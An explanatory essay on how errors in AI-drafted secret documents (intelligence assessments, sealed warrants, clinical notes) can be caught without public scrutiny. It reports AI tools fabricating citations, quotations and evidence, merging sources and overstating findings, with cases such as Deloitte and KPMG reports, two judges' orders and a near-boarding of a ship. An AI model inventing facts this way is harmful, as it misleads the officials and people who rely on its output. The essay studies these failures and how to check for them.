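# Checking AI-assisted documents that the public will never see

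## Documents no outsider will read, and how AI now helps write them

Governments, courts, hospitals and law firms write many documents that the public never sees, such as an intelligence agency's assessment of a foreign weapons programme, a psychiatrist's notes on a patient, or a judge's order allowing a wiretap. The people who write these documents now have much the same AI tools as everyone else. These language models can draft, summarise and translate, but they sometimes make mistakes in fluent, confident prose. Outsiders often notice such mistakes in published reports and open court filings, but they can't catch them in documents they never see.

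A *never-released document* is a work product that law, a court order or a duty of confidentiality keeps from the public for as long as it is in use, and perhaps permanently. The definition specifies the period of use because many secrets eventually come out. A historian who opens an archive in 2056 can correct the record of a raid in 2026, but it will be too late to prevent the raid. A work product is something a person or a machine composed, such as an assessment or a warrant application. The photographs and intercepts it is based on are evidence, not work product.

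The secrecy comes in three legal forms. *Classified* documents are state secrets. In the United States an official marks them Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm their disclosure could do to national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read them. Most intelligence assessments fall here, as does weapons work. (Data on the design of nuclear weapons are secret by statute from the moment someone writes them down, with or without a stamp.)

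*Sealed* documents are court records that a judge or a statute has closed to the public, as with most juvenile cases and with search warrants that the police have yet to carry out. The police write the application for a secret warrant and a judge reads it, but the person whose home it concerns doesn't know it exists. The defence will often get to see the application if charges follow, but if the search turns up nothing, the judge may be the only person outside the police who ever reads it.

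*Confidential* documents are the broadest and most loosely defined group. Clinical notes and legal advice are confidential because a professional owes a duty to a patient or client. Arbitration awards are usually confidential because the parties agreed to it, and police intelligence is confidential because releasing it could expose informants or spoil an investigation. "Confidential" is used here in its everyday sense, not as the name of the lowest American classification level.

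These forms differ in practice by who can lift the secrecy. A client may publish her lawyer's advice, and a judge can unseal a file over the objections of the police who compiled it. For classified work and police intelligence, the body that decides whether anyone can see a document is often the one that an error in it would embarrass.

### Hard cases

Some documents are secret only in part. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published their conclusions about Russian interference in the 2016 election but kept much of the supporting evidence classified. Readers could dispute the reasoning and wording, but they couldn't examine the intercepts. It makes sense to treat this as two documents, one public and one never released, because a mistake in reading the evidence would be in the unreleased one.

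Outsiders can check only the legible parts of a redacted report. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 analytic products. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds, and an internal review agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards. AI was not the issue. Stabile (2026), a scholar at American University, read a redacted version of one assessment, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and judged its analysis strong in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*. Enough of the text was legible for him to disagree publicly with the two closed reviews, but he had no basis for judging the redacted parts.

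The definition covers the slides and speaking notes for an oral briefing but not the talk, which leaves no text. AI is making this distinction less clear. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes a hypothetical ambassador who asks an AI system about the latest threats in the half hour before a meeting. The author says parts of this scenario already exist. Unless the system logs its answers, nobody can later check what the ambassador read.

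A leaked document is still legally secret even when it is widely read, and outsiders scrutinize it as closely as a published one. But nobody can plan a system of checks around leaks, and leakers choose which documents to release.

A patient who can read her own clinical note is an *outside reader*, meaning someone who neither belongs to nor was chosen by the body that produced the document. She may well notice if the note lists an operation she never had. She is less likely to notice a wrong inference from a blood test, and because she sees only her own note, she can't tell whether the same mistake appears in hundreds of others. *Public scrutiny* is examination by outside readers whom nobody selected and who are free to publish what they find. A note whose only outside reader is the patient has no public scrutiny, so it counts as never-released.

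### The errors AI brings in

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to write up a foreign factory from three pieces of evidence: a satellite photograph of new storage tanks, an intercepted call in which a manager talks about perhaps expanding next year, and an informant's report that the plant makes fertiliser. The draft could go wrong in at least five ways.

The draft could mention a visit by the defence minister that appears nowhere in the evidence, or cite a fourth report, with a plausible serial number, that does not exist. Both would be *fabrications* (often called hallucinations): facts, events, quotations or sources that an AI system invents and states as real. The draft could also misreport real evidence. Changing the manager's "perhaps" to "will" would be overstatement, and leaving out the fertiliser would be omission. If the tanks in the photograph belong to the plant next door, linking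 them to the manager's phone call would be a merging of sources, and would produce an expanding chemical store that neither source supports. Merging is a natural hazard of asking a machine to combine many fragments into one account.

A careful reader with only the finished page could catch little of this. She might know that the minister was abroad that week, or notice that the summary is more certain than the paragraphs it summarises, or that two dates can't both be right. The page does give her the citation for the invented report, but she has to look it up to find out that the report doesn't exist. Anyone with a search engine can do that for a published paper, but checking a classified one requires an account on the right database.

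Readers cannot detect an omission from the text alone. They usually cannot detect a merged claim either, and it may read better than an accurate draft would because the unresolved details are gone. To find these errors, someone has to compare the text with the evidence claim by claim.

The errors that are easiest to see are also not necessarily the ones that matter. A *material error* is one that could have changed the decision the document supported. The minister's visit might be irrelevant to that decision, while the missing fertiliser might be central to it.

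Some of the damage may be slower. In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, the US naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error". The essay is about digital tools in general and offers no measurements. If it is right, though, checking documents for false sentences will miss some of the harm.

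### What the CIA has disclosed

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke about AI at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry between states. He said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The projects included tasks such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

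It is unclear how much of that report AI wrote on its own. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. The difference matters a great deal for catching errors. If an analyst reviewed the draft, at least one person with access to the evidence read it before it went out. Otherwise, its first human reader may have been the official it was meant to inform. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or describes how it was checked.

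Ellis said more about the agency's plans. It intends to build AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use, within two years according to Semafor. They would help draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the front of an assessment that are often the only part a busy reader reads. They would also edit for clarity, flag trends, and compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, its professional rules on matters such as sourcing and how to express doubt. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

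He also said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them and, according to The Decoder, stressed that people will go on making the important decisions. Outsiders can't easily assess that assurance. Drafting a key judgment is a fair part of the thinking, and an analyst who starts from a finished sentence is in a different position from one who starts from the evidence. The comparison with tradecraft standards is also limited, because a draft can cite its sources and state its confidence as the standards require and still rest on a misread intercept.

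The CIA seems aware that the rules are unfinished. The Cipher Brief's piece reports Ellis as saying that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. It also lists open questions, including how much confidence a machine-generated finding deserves and how a reader can tell it from a human judgment. The same piece asserts that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it gives no example and makes the claim in a passage about imagery, so it is weak evidence about written assessments. The agency is still adopting AI while these questions are open. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports Ratcliffe's position that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the CIA has to move fast.

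### AI on military networks

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon runs commercial AI models on both its classified and unclassified systems. After a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the department began replacing Anthropic's models on its classified systems, and in September 2026 Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said the move was about 90% complete. Work on Maven, a military data platform from the company Palantir, had switched months earlier, and its users have since tried models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael also said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied solely on one model, because he worried about falling behind the best technology. Relying on one model also exposes the department to that model's habitual mistakes, and using several vendors should reduce that risk, provided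 their models don't all fail in the same places.

The most widely circulated figures cover GenAI.mil, the War Department's general AI platform for unclassified work. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports its weekly use, which doesn't measure use on the secret networks. The platform is still relevant because many never-released documents contain controlled unclassified information, which requires no clearance but which law or policy restricts. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, notes that the platform's new OpenAI and xAI tools are accredited for this kind of information.

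Staff are under pressure from above to use AI tools. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff had been ordered to stay out of the office if they were bringing a product that had not been through AI at least once. Officials have boasted of using the platform for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Outside the military, clinicians who treat US veterans use AI chat tools for patient notes. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels" (CNN, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). In October the Pentagon also launched a pilot that uses AI to handle classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*),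 so AI may help manage who can read a document as well as help write it.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) sets out the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently helped it pass as an ordinary one. Aircraft were in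 the air and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

The account rests on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. It looks like a case of merged sources, but because the report is still secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the merging caused the mistake or the model made up the cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

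The officials who stopped the boarding had the clearance to examine the evidence, and a strong reason to do so because an armed operation was about to begin. Most secret documents settle small decisions and then go into a file, where no journalist, rival expert or injured party can read them and object. Only people with access can find the errors in them.

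## What outside readers do for a faulty document

Outside readers find the errors in a faulty document and press the author to correct them. Authors who expect such readers may take more care beforehand, and other authors can learn what to check from each mistake that comes to light. A body that keeps its documents secret gives up these benefits, and how much it gives up depends on how well public scrutiny works on documents that anyone can read. Five faulty documents from 2025 give some idea: two consulting reports by Deloitte, one by KPMG, and two orders by US federal judges.

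### Who found the errors

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report, which is dated 4 July 2025. Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found more than a dozen fabrications credited to his own colleagues. Deloitte and the department had both missed them. Rudge needed no inside information because he knew the field and could look up the titles. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* dates the discovery to August, less than two months after the date on the report. According to Fortune (2025), Rudge alerted the press, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Emails the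 department later released include a reporter's enquiry that passes on an academic's list of errors.

The errors in the second Deloitte report took longer to come to light. On 29 May 2025, the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* announced a ten-year forecast of the Canadian province's need for health workers, with more than 100 recommendations. The plan was 526 pages long and cost 1.6 million Canadian dollars. Almost six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that don't exist. The radio station VOCM reported at least four such citations. The province's health department had published the plan without noticing them.

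On 28 October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, compared the report's 45 citations with their sources and found that only five were accurate. It published this finding on 12 June 2026, seven and a half months after the report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the Financial Times verified them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report said about their own use of AI.

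A KPMG spokesperson told Going Concern, an accounting news site, that the firm expects staff to use human oversight "to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that nobody did this. It guesses that someone asked an AI research tool for case studies, and that the tool merged sources and exaggerated them. KPMG has not confirmed how much of the report AI produced.

The lawyers in the two court cases caught the errors much faster. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's chambers issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June 2025, and defence counsel wrote to point out mistakes on 22 July. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's chambers issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July, the defendants asked for a correction, and a new version replaced it on 23 July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*,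 the errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, invented quotations attributed to defendants, and references to people who had nothing to do with the case.

Neither order had been through the usual checks. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that chambers had docketed an early draft by mistake. Normally every draft goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. Wingate (2025) gave nearly the same account of his own order, except that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity.

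Five cases are too few to prove anything about speed, but it makes sense that lawyers whose clients were bound by the documents found errors fastest, while those in the KPMG report, which bound nobody, went unnoticed longest. The defence lawyers would have read those orders even if the cases had been sealed, so a court order that both sides receive still gets some checking when it is secret.

### What got corrected

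An author can ignore a reader who correctly points out an error. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a California lawyer whose opponent asked the court to dismiss her case because she had relied on fabricated decisions. She replied by accusing him of incompetence for failing to find them. Publicity makes such a reply harder to sustain. Courts also seem to be more lenient with people who admit mistakes. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious penalties were markedly less common when the lawyer had promptly admitted the mistake.

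In Australia, the corrected version was dated 26 September, twelve weeks after the original. A notice from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) describes it as making "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". BusinessNow.mt reported that the new version also disclosed Deloitte's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o in preparing the report, which the original had left out. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about 439,000 Australian dollars, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

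KPMG withdrew its report after the organisations it described objected, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. By then the report had been in circulation for months. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned of "secondary hallucinations", where people and AI systems repeat a false claim because a respected firm made it. Withdrawing the report doesn't retract the claims others have already repeated.

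Newfoundland's government asked Deloitte to review its own work, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Deloitte promised to check every citation but said within days that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", as quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. It is hard for outsiders to assess whether the recommendations hold up. CTV News found that one of the invented articles purported to weigh the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas, and Fortune (2025), covering the Canadian report, says the plan drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness conclusions. If the province was choosing between those two ways of hiring, the fake article could well have been a material error. A resident's complaint led the province's professional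 body for accountants to open an investigation, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*.

The judges corrected their orders quickly but took much longer to explain the mistakes. An order from Wingate's court on 1 August called them "clerical". The judges gave a fuller explanation only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both of them on 6 October to ask whether AI was involved. Their answers became public on 23 October. The lawyers had already got the text fixed, which was all their clients needed, but it took a reader with no stake in either case to find out how the errors had happened.

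Both judges also took the faulty versions off the public docket so that nobody would cite them. Wingate's faulty version is still available because someone had attached it to a later motion. A secret body that replaces a faulty document can usually remove the original much more thoroughly, so nobody outside can compare the two.

### Whether exposure makes authors more careful

Deterrence works on authors who already know they should check and do so because they fear getting caught, while teaching reaches people who didn't know what could go wrong. Deterrence, teaching and better AI could each reduce later errors, so it is hard to tell which one caused any improvement.

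The consulting cases are not encouraging. KPMG published its report three weeks after Deloitte's refund made international news. The report may have been almost finished by then, but KPMG had another seven months to recheck the footnotes. Deloitte's Canadian firm had about three months, between the discovery of the Australian errors and the Independent's story, to recheck the Newfoundland plan. If anyone there did, they did not announce any corrections.

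Courts provide far more data, largely because one person collects it. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, began listing decisions from around the world that deal with AI fabrications. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out mere accusations, and Charlotin says it does not cover every fake citation. The list had 719 cases in mid-December 2025 (Social Science Space, *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents*, 2026) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

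The early history suggests that deterrence was weak. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had at first defended the citations and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The case became famous, but the number of such cases kept rising for more than two years. Social Science Space found that most of the 51 fines imposed in the United States by December 2025 were below $5,000. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a federal court's view that lesser sanctions "have been insufficient to deter the conduct". In Britain the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller list of confirmed and suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he writes that he was wrong to expect better technology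 to have largely solved the problem by now.

Charlotin's case counts have started to fall, though. He counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, not fear of punishment. Liu and her co-authors found no steady improvement in the models they tested, the latest of which dated from late 2025. The rate of invented citations dropped from around 25% in early ChatGPT models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. If Charlotin is right, the improvement came after late 2025.

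Some of the fall may also be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 719 in mid-December 2025. A few of the extra 225 will be decisions from the last two weeks of that December. Most of the others must have been added late, and the count for autumn 2026 will probably grow too. The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's statement in February that the problem now often involves false quotations and misstatements of law. These are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

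The evidence for teaching is better, because procedures have changed. After the episode in his chambers, Neals replaced a spoken ban on AI with a written one. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to compulsory disclosure, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Readers have learned too. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) tells lawyers that they can no longer assume the authorities an opponent cites exist. The Independent examined the Newfoundland health plan after a scandal over fabricated sources in the province's education report.

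### Opponent or judge?

In a lawsuit, each side's filings have two outside readers, the opposing lawyers and the judge. It would be useful to know which of them catches more fabrications, since many sealed proceedings have only the judge, but there seems to be no published count. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, in which the opposing side, the court or both had identified the problem, but did not count them separately. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opponents often point out the fakes and judges sometimes do, but gives no figures.

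Individual cases show that opponents can miss a great deal. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 for fabricated citations and quotations. According to the ABA Journal, the court refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief, along with ten other citations that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the problem.

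A judge's method of checking a document can be very simple. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a court that discovered that cited cases did not exist by "the old-fashioned process of looking up the key cases cited by the lawyers". A judge can check a secret document equally well this way, as long as it cites published law. But the judge has no library in which to look up the facts in a secret warrant application.

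### How many errors outsiders really catch

We know about these cases because outsiders caught the errors, so the cases don't show that outsiders catch most of the AI errors that matter. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 100 invented citations in a year. Its staff remove 95 without telling anyone, and outside readers find four of the remaining five. The public knows about only those four, which are 4% of the total. If the staff had removed just ten and readers had found the same four, the news coverage would have been the same. The known errors are an unrepresentative sample because of a selection effect, in which the way an error is found determines whether the public hears of it.

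The share of errors that outside readers catch is unknown, and so is the quality of the internal checks. The two judges' orders show that a chambers can lose track of a draft, but they don't help here because both skipped the normal review. People outside the chambers can't tell whether the citation checkers would have caught those errors, or how many others they catch in an ordinary month.

Court data have the same problem. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) collected 520 cases of known or suspected AI use from ten jurisdictions and described them as probably the "tip of the iceberg". The report notes that a court may catch misuse early and never mention it in the final decision, or may refer a lawyer to a regulator and keep the name out of the public judgment. Other cases go unnoticed or unpublished. The United States accounts for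 319 of the 520, partly because it has so many courts and partly because the public can read federal court filings online. In Australia, filings are often closed and many courts publish only selected decisions. A country with open files will tend to look worse than one with closed files even if its lawyers are equally careful. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knows of such incidents anecdotally but does not systematically track them.

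By the same logic, knowing of few AI errors in secret documents is no evidence that such errors are rare. A few do become public, like the football match that AI invented in a restricted West Midlands Police report, but only in unusual circumstances.

Publication doesn't guarantee careful reading either. In January 2026 GPTZero reported more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). Expert reviewers had approved those papers, and they presumably read AI research better than most of the public. The Newfoundland plan covered staffing for a whole province's health service, yet its false citations stood for almost six months. A dull report on a small subject may never get a reader like Rudge. Software that checks citations in bulk should help, but companies that publicise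 their findings have good reason to start with famous names.

Outside readers can check some errors more easily than others. They can quickly look up an invented title, but they have to read a real court decision to discover that it doesn't support the claim attached to it. Liu and her co-authors left out that kind of error when they measured how often models invent citations, so they describe their figures as a lower bound. A wrong inference from private data is even harder to catch because outside readers can't see the data. Fabricated references therefore dominate the public record, which may reflect what readers can check more than which mistakes AI makes most often.

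The Australian report illustrates the limit of what outside readers can check. Deloitte's main task was to compare a working computer system with the policies and business rules it was supposed to follow. Rudge could show that the report cited books nobody had written. If Deloitte had also misread the system's records and concluded that a faulty penalty rule was working properly, he would have needed access to those records to find out.

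## What a replacement for outside readers would have to supply

When nobody outside can read a document, people inside have to find its errors. *Internal checking* is every check that happens without public access, from a colleague's review of a draft to an audit by an *inspector general*, a watchdog within government who has legal access to an agency's records and a duty to report on it. Anyone who thinks internal checking can replace public scrutiny relies on five premises, whether or not they spell them out:

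1. Reviewers can reach the evidence behind the document.
2. They are competent to judge it.
3. They do not share the author's blind spots.
4. They gain more by reporting an error than by letting it pass.
5. When they report an error, someone corrects it.

All five conditions have to hold for the same error, because a reviewer who notices a mistake but tells no one doesn't help get it corrected.

### Finding the error

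Insiders' great advantage is access to the evidence. In the imaginary report on a foreign factory, a colleague with the right clearance can play the intercepted call and hear the manager say "perhaps" where the draft has "will". She can also find the informant's report about fertiliser that the draft left out. If the agency published the draft but kept the evidence secret, outside readers could do neither, however many there were. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by going back to the underlying intelligence. Good internal checking could catch overstatement, omission and merged sources better than public scrutiny.

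But a clearance doesn't give access to every file. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein recalls that as a government lawyer he could barely see what was going on around him. His guest Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is cleared for the nuclear secrets in one case but not for a counter-terrorism operation. If an AI tool draws on several compartments of classified information, perhaps only a few very senior officials could check the whole draft, and they are unlikely to have the time.

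Competent reviewers are harder to find for a secret document because the readers of a public one select themselves. Deloitte probably wouldn't have thought to ask a health law scholar to check the footnotes in a report on a computer system, but Rudge read it anyway and knew his colleagues' work. An agency has to guess in advance which kind of expert a secret draft needs, then find one with a clearance. Some AI errors can be caught without an expert, since comparing a summary with a transcript mostly takes patience, but it takes a chemical engineer to judge whether a set of storage tanks suits fertiliser or nerve gas.

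A *shared blind spot* is a class of errors that all the reviewers miss for the same reason. If everyone on the weapons desk already believes that the factory makes chemical arms, a draft that leaves out the fertiliser will look right to all of them. *Deep Secrecy*, by the law professor Pozen, describes the extreme case, in which a small group of similarly situated officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. According to Deeks, Pozen's remedy is to share the secret with more people, and more kinds of people. Using AI to check AI may not help much, since studies have found that different models often make the same mistakes.

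### How many reviewers it takes

Some arithmetic shows how much damage a shared blind spot can do. All the numbers here are invented, and estimating real ones is a separate problem. The *detection rate* of a check is the share of the errors present that it finds. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance, q, of finding a given error, and that one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. Each reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − q, so n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

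1 − (1 − q)^n

If reviewers were independent, a handful of careful people could replace a large public. Two hundred casual readers with a 1% chance each of finding an error would find it about 87% of the time. Three insiders with a 40% chance each would find it about 78% of the time, and four would match the casual readers.

Suppose that 30% of the errors lie in a shared blind spot, where no insider finds anything, and that each insider still finds 40% of all errors on average. Each must then find about 57% of the errors outside the blind spot (40 divided by 70). Three insiders together find about 92% of those, which is 64% of the total. The agency can't raise that total above 70% by adding more insiders.

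| Insiders | Errors found, no shared blind spot | Errors found, 30% in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | just under 70% |

The top row is the worrying one, because an agency that tested its reviewers one at a time would get 40% in either column and couldn't tell which one applied to it.

Public readers also can't find some errors, because only the secret evidence could reveal them. If half the errors are like this, the 200 readers find 43% of the total, compared with 64% for the three insiders. The readers would find more than the insiders only if at least about three-quarters of the errors were visible on the page. Many documents also get far fewer than 200 attentive readers, and 20 would find only about 18% of the visible errors.

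The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable, so it undervalues specialists. Two independent reviewers who each find half the errors will find 75% between them. If one finds 90% and the other 10%, they will find 91%, although their average is still 50%. An agency that can afford one more reviewer may do better to look for a specialist like Rudge than to add another generalist.

### Reporting and correcting it

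Outsiders usually gain by exposing an error. Lawyers win motions, and GPTZero attracts customers. A reviewer inside an agency who flags an error delays the product and annoys its author, and perhaps the boss waiting for it. If she lets it pass, probably no outsider will ever find out. She has a much stronger reason to speak up when the mistake would soon endanger colleagues, as with the armed team preparing to board the ship. Agencies can also employ people solely to find faults, but they still depend on the agency for promotion.

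An analyst who finds an error in a classified draft depends on her superiors to correct it. Grassley could publish his questions to the two judges, and they answered, but an analyst whose boss ignores her objection can't legally take the draft to a newspaper. However, a secret agency that logs who opened an assessment can send all of them the correction, whereas KPMG has no way to know who repeated the claims in its withdrawn report.

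Losses at each stage compound. Suppose the three insiders with the shared blind spot find 64% of the errors and report 80% of those, and their superiors act on 80% of the reports. The agency then corrects about 41% of its errors. Unlimited reviewers would raise that to only about 45%, so the agency would gain more by protecting the people who report errors than by hiring more reviewers.

### Secrecy surrogates

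Governments already have people who are supposed to look at secrets on the public's behalf. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, uses that term for those who can see secrets that ordinary citizens can't, and who can improve secret operations and curb abuses. Her later Just Security article, *The Double Black Box*, lists the traditional surrogates as Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Deeks is concerned with illegality as much as error, but one abuse she describes is using secrecy to hide wrong or inadequate intelligence. She adds that secrecy can also cause bad work, because fewer people can ask for an explanation.

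Congress has trouble meeting at least three of the five premises. The executive branch largely controls what the intelligence committees see, and Deeks notes that it took Congress almost a year to obtain the rules for offensive cyber operations. The House committee had about two dozen staff to oversee an intelligence community of 107,000 people in 2017. Its members get little credit from voters for this work, and some prefer not to hear about a controversial programme in case it goes badly.

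Judges with life tenure have less to fear from politics, but they can rule only on cases that someone brings, and they tend to defer to the executive on national security. Deeks considers the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, an exception and a credible check. Whistleblowers often know the material very well, but they risk retaliation even though the law forbids it.

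Government lawyers can step in before an operation starts, but they work for the people they advise. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined other groups in opposing a bill that would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The coalition wrote in its letter that these lawyers use their influence "entirely in secret". On paper, inspectors general come closest to meeting the premises, because the law gives them both access and a duty to report.

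In 2020, Deeks added technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies to the list. The government needs their cooperation, so it has to persuade them that its intelligence is sound. Allies have their own intelligence, and several resisted American warnings about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Deeks calls her conclusions tentative because so little of the evidence is public. Still, people with different sources and employers are less likely to miss the same things an agency misses. Judging by the arithmetic, adding one of them is probably worth more than adding another reviewer from the same office.

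These surrogates all spend most of their time on programmes and operations. Apart from the surveillance court, which reads individual applications, few routinely compare a document with its evidence line by line.

### The double black box

Deeks's 2025 book, also called *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI makes the surrogates' work harder. The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner box is the AI systems that agencies are now placing behind that secrecy, whose reasoning even the designers struggle to follow.

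*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, gives her reasons. Government lawyers will find it hard to trace the data behind a system, especially one that a contractor trained, or to know whether its predictions rest on "hidden hallucinations". They have had trouble with simpler technology. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Power also shifts to engineers, who decide what a system should prioritise and may have no training in law or policy.

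Deeks also expects knowledge of AI to be scarce. Officials at various levels freely told staff of a national commission on AI that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. If even fewer people than usual can judge a secret system, those few may fall into groupthink. And when something goes wrong, outsiders who already can't tell which agency was responsible will also have to work out which developer or user to blame, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability".

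Her argument is most convincing for systems that pick targets or predict behaviour, where a reviewer may have nothing to compare the output with. Written documents are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a draft with a transcript without knowing how the model works. The inner box becomes a serious problem for documents when AI also chooses what the analyst reads. If a model selects 12 intercepts out of 10,000, a reviewer who checks the draft against those 12 won't learn what the model left out.

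Rozenshtein objected in his interview with Deeks that humans are black boxes too, and often give false explanations of their own decisions without realising it. Deeks agreed, but said Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with a machine. Rozenshtein also objected that hearings and official approvals open only the outer box. Deeks conceded that they probably can't reach the inner one directly, but thought officials who expect Congress to ask why a system chose a target will want systems that can give reasons. Congress could also withhold money until a system became accurate enough. Since Deeks warns that AI systems may make up their explanations, asking for error rates looks like a better approach than asking for reasons.

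### Her remedies and their critics

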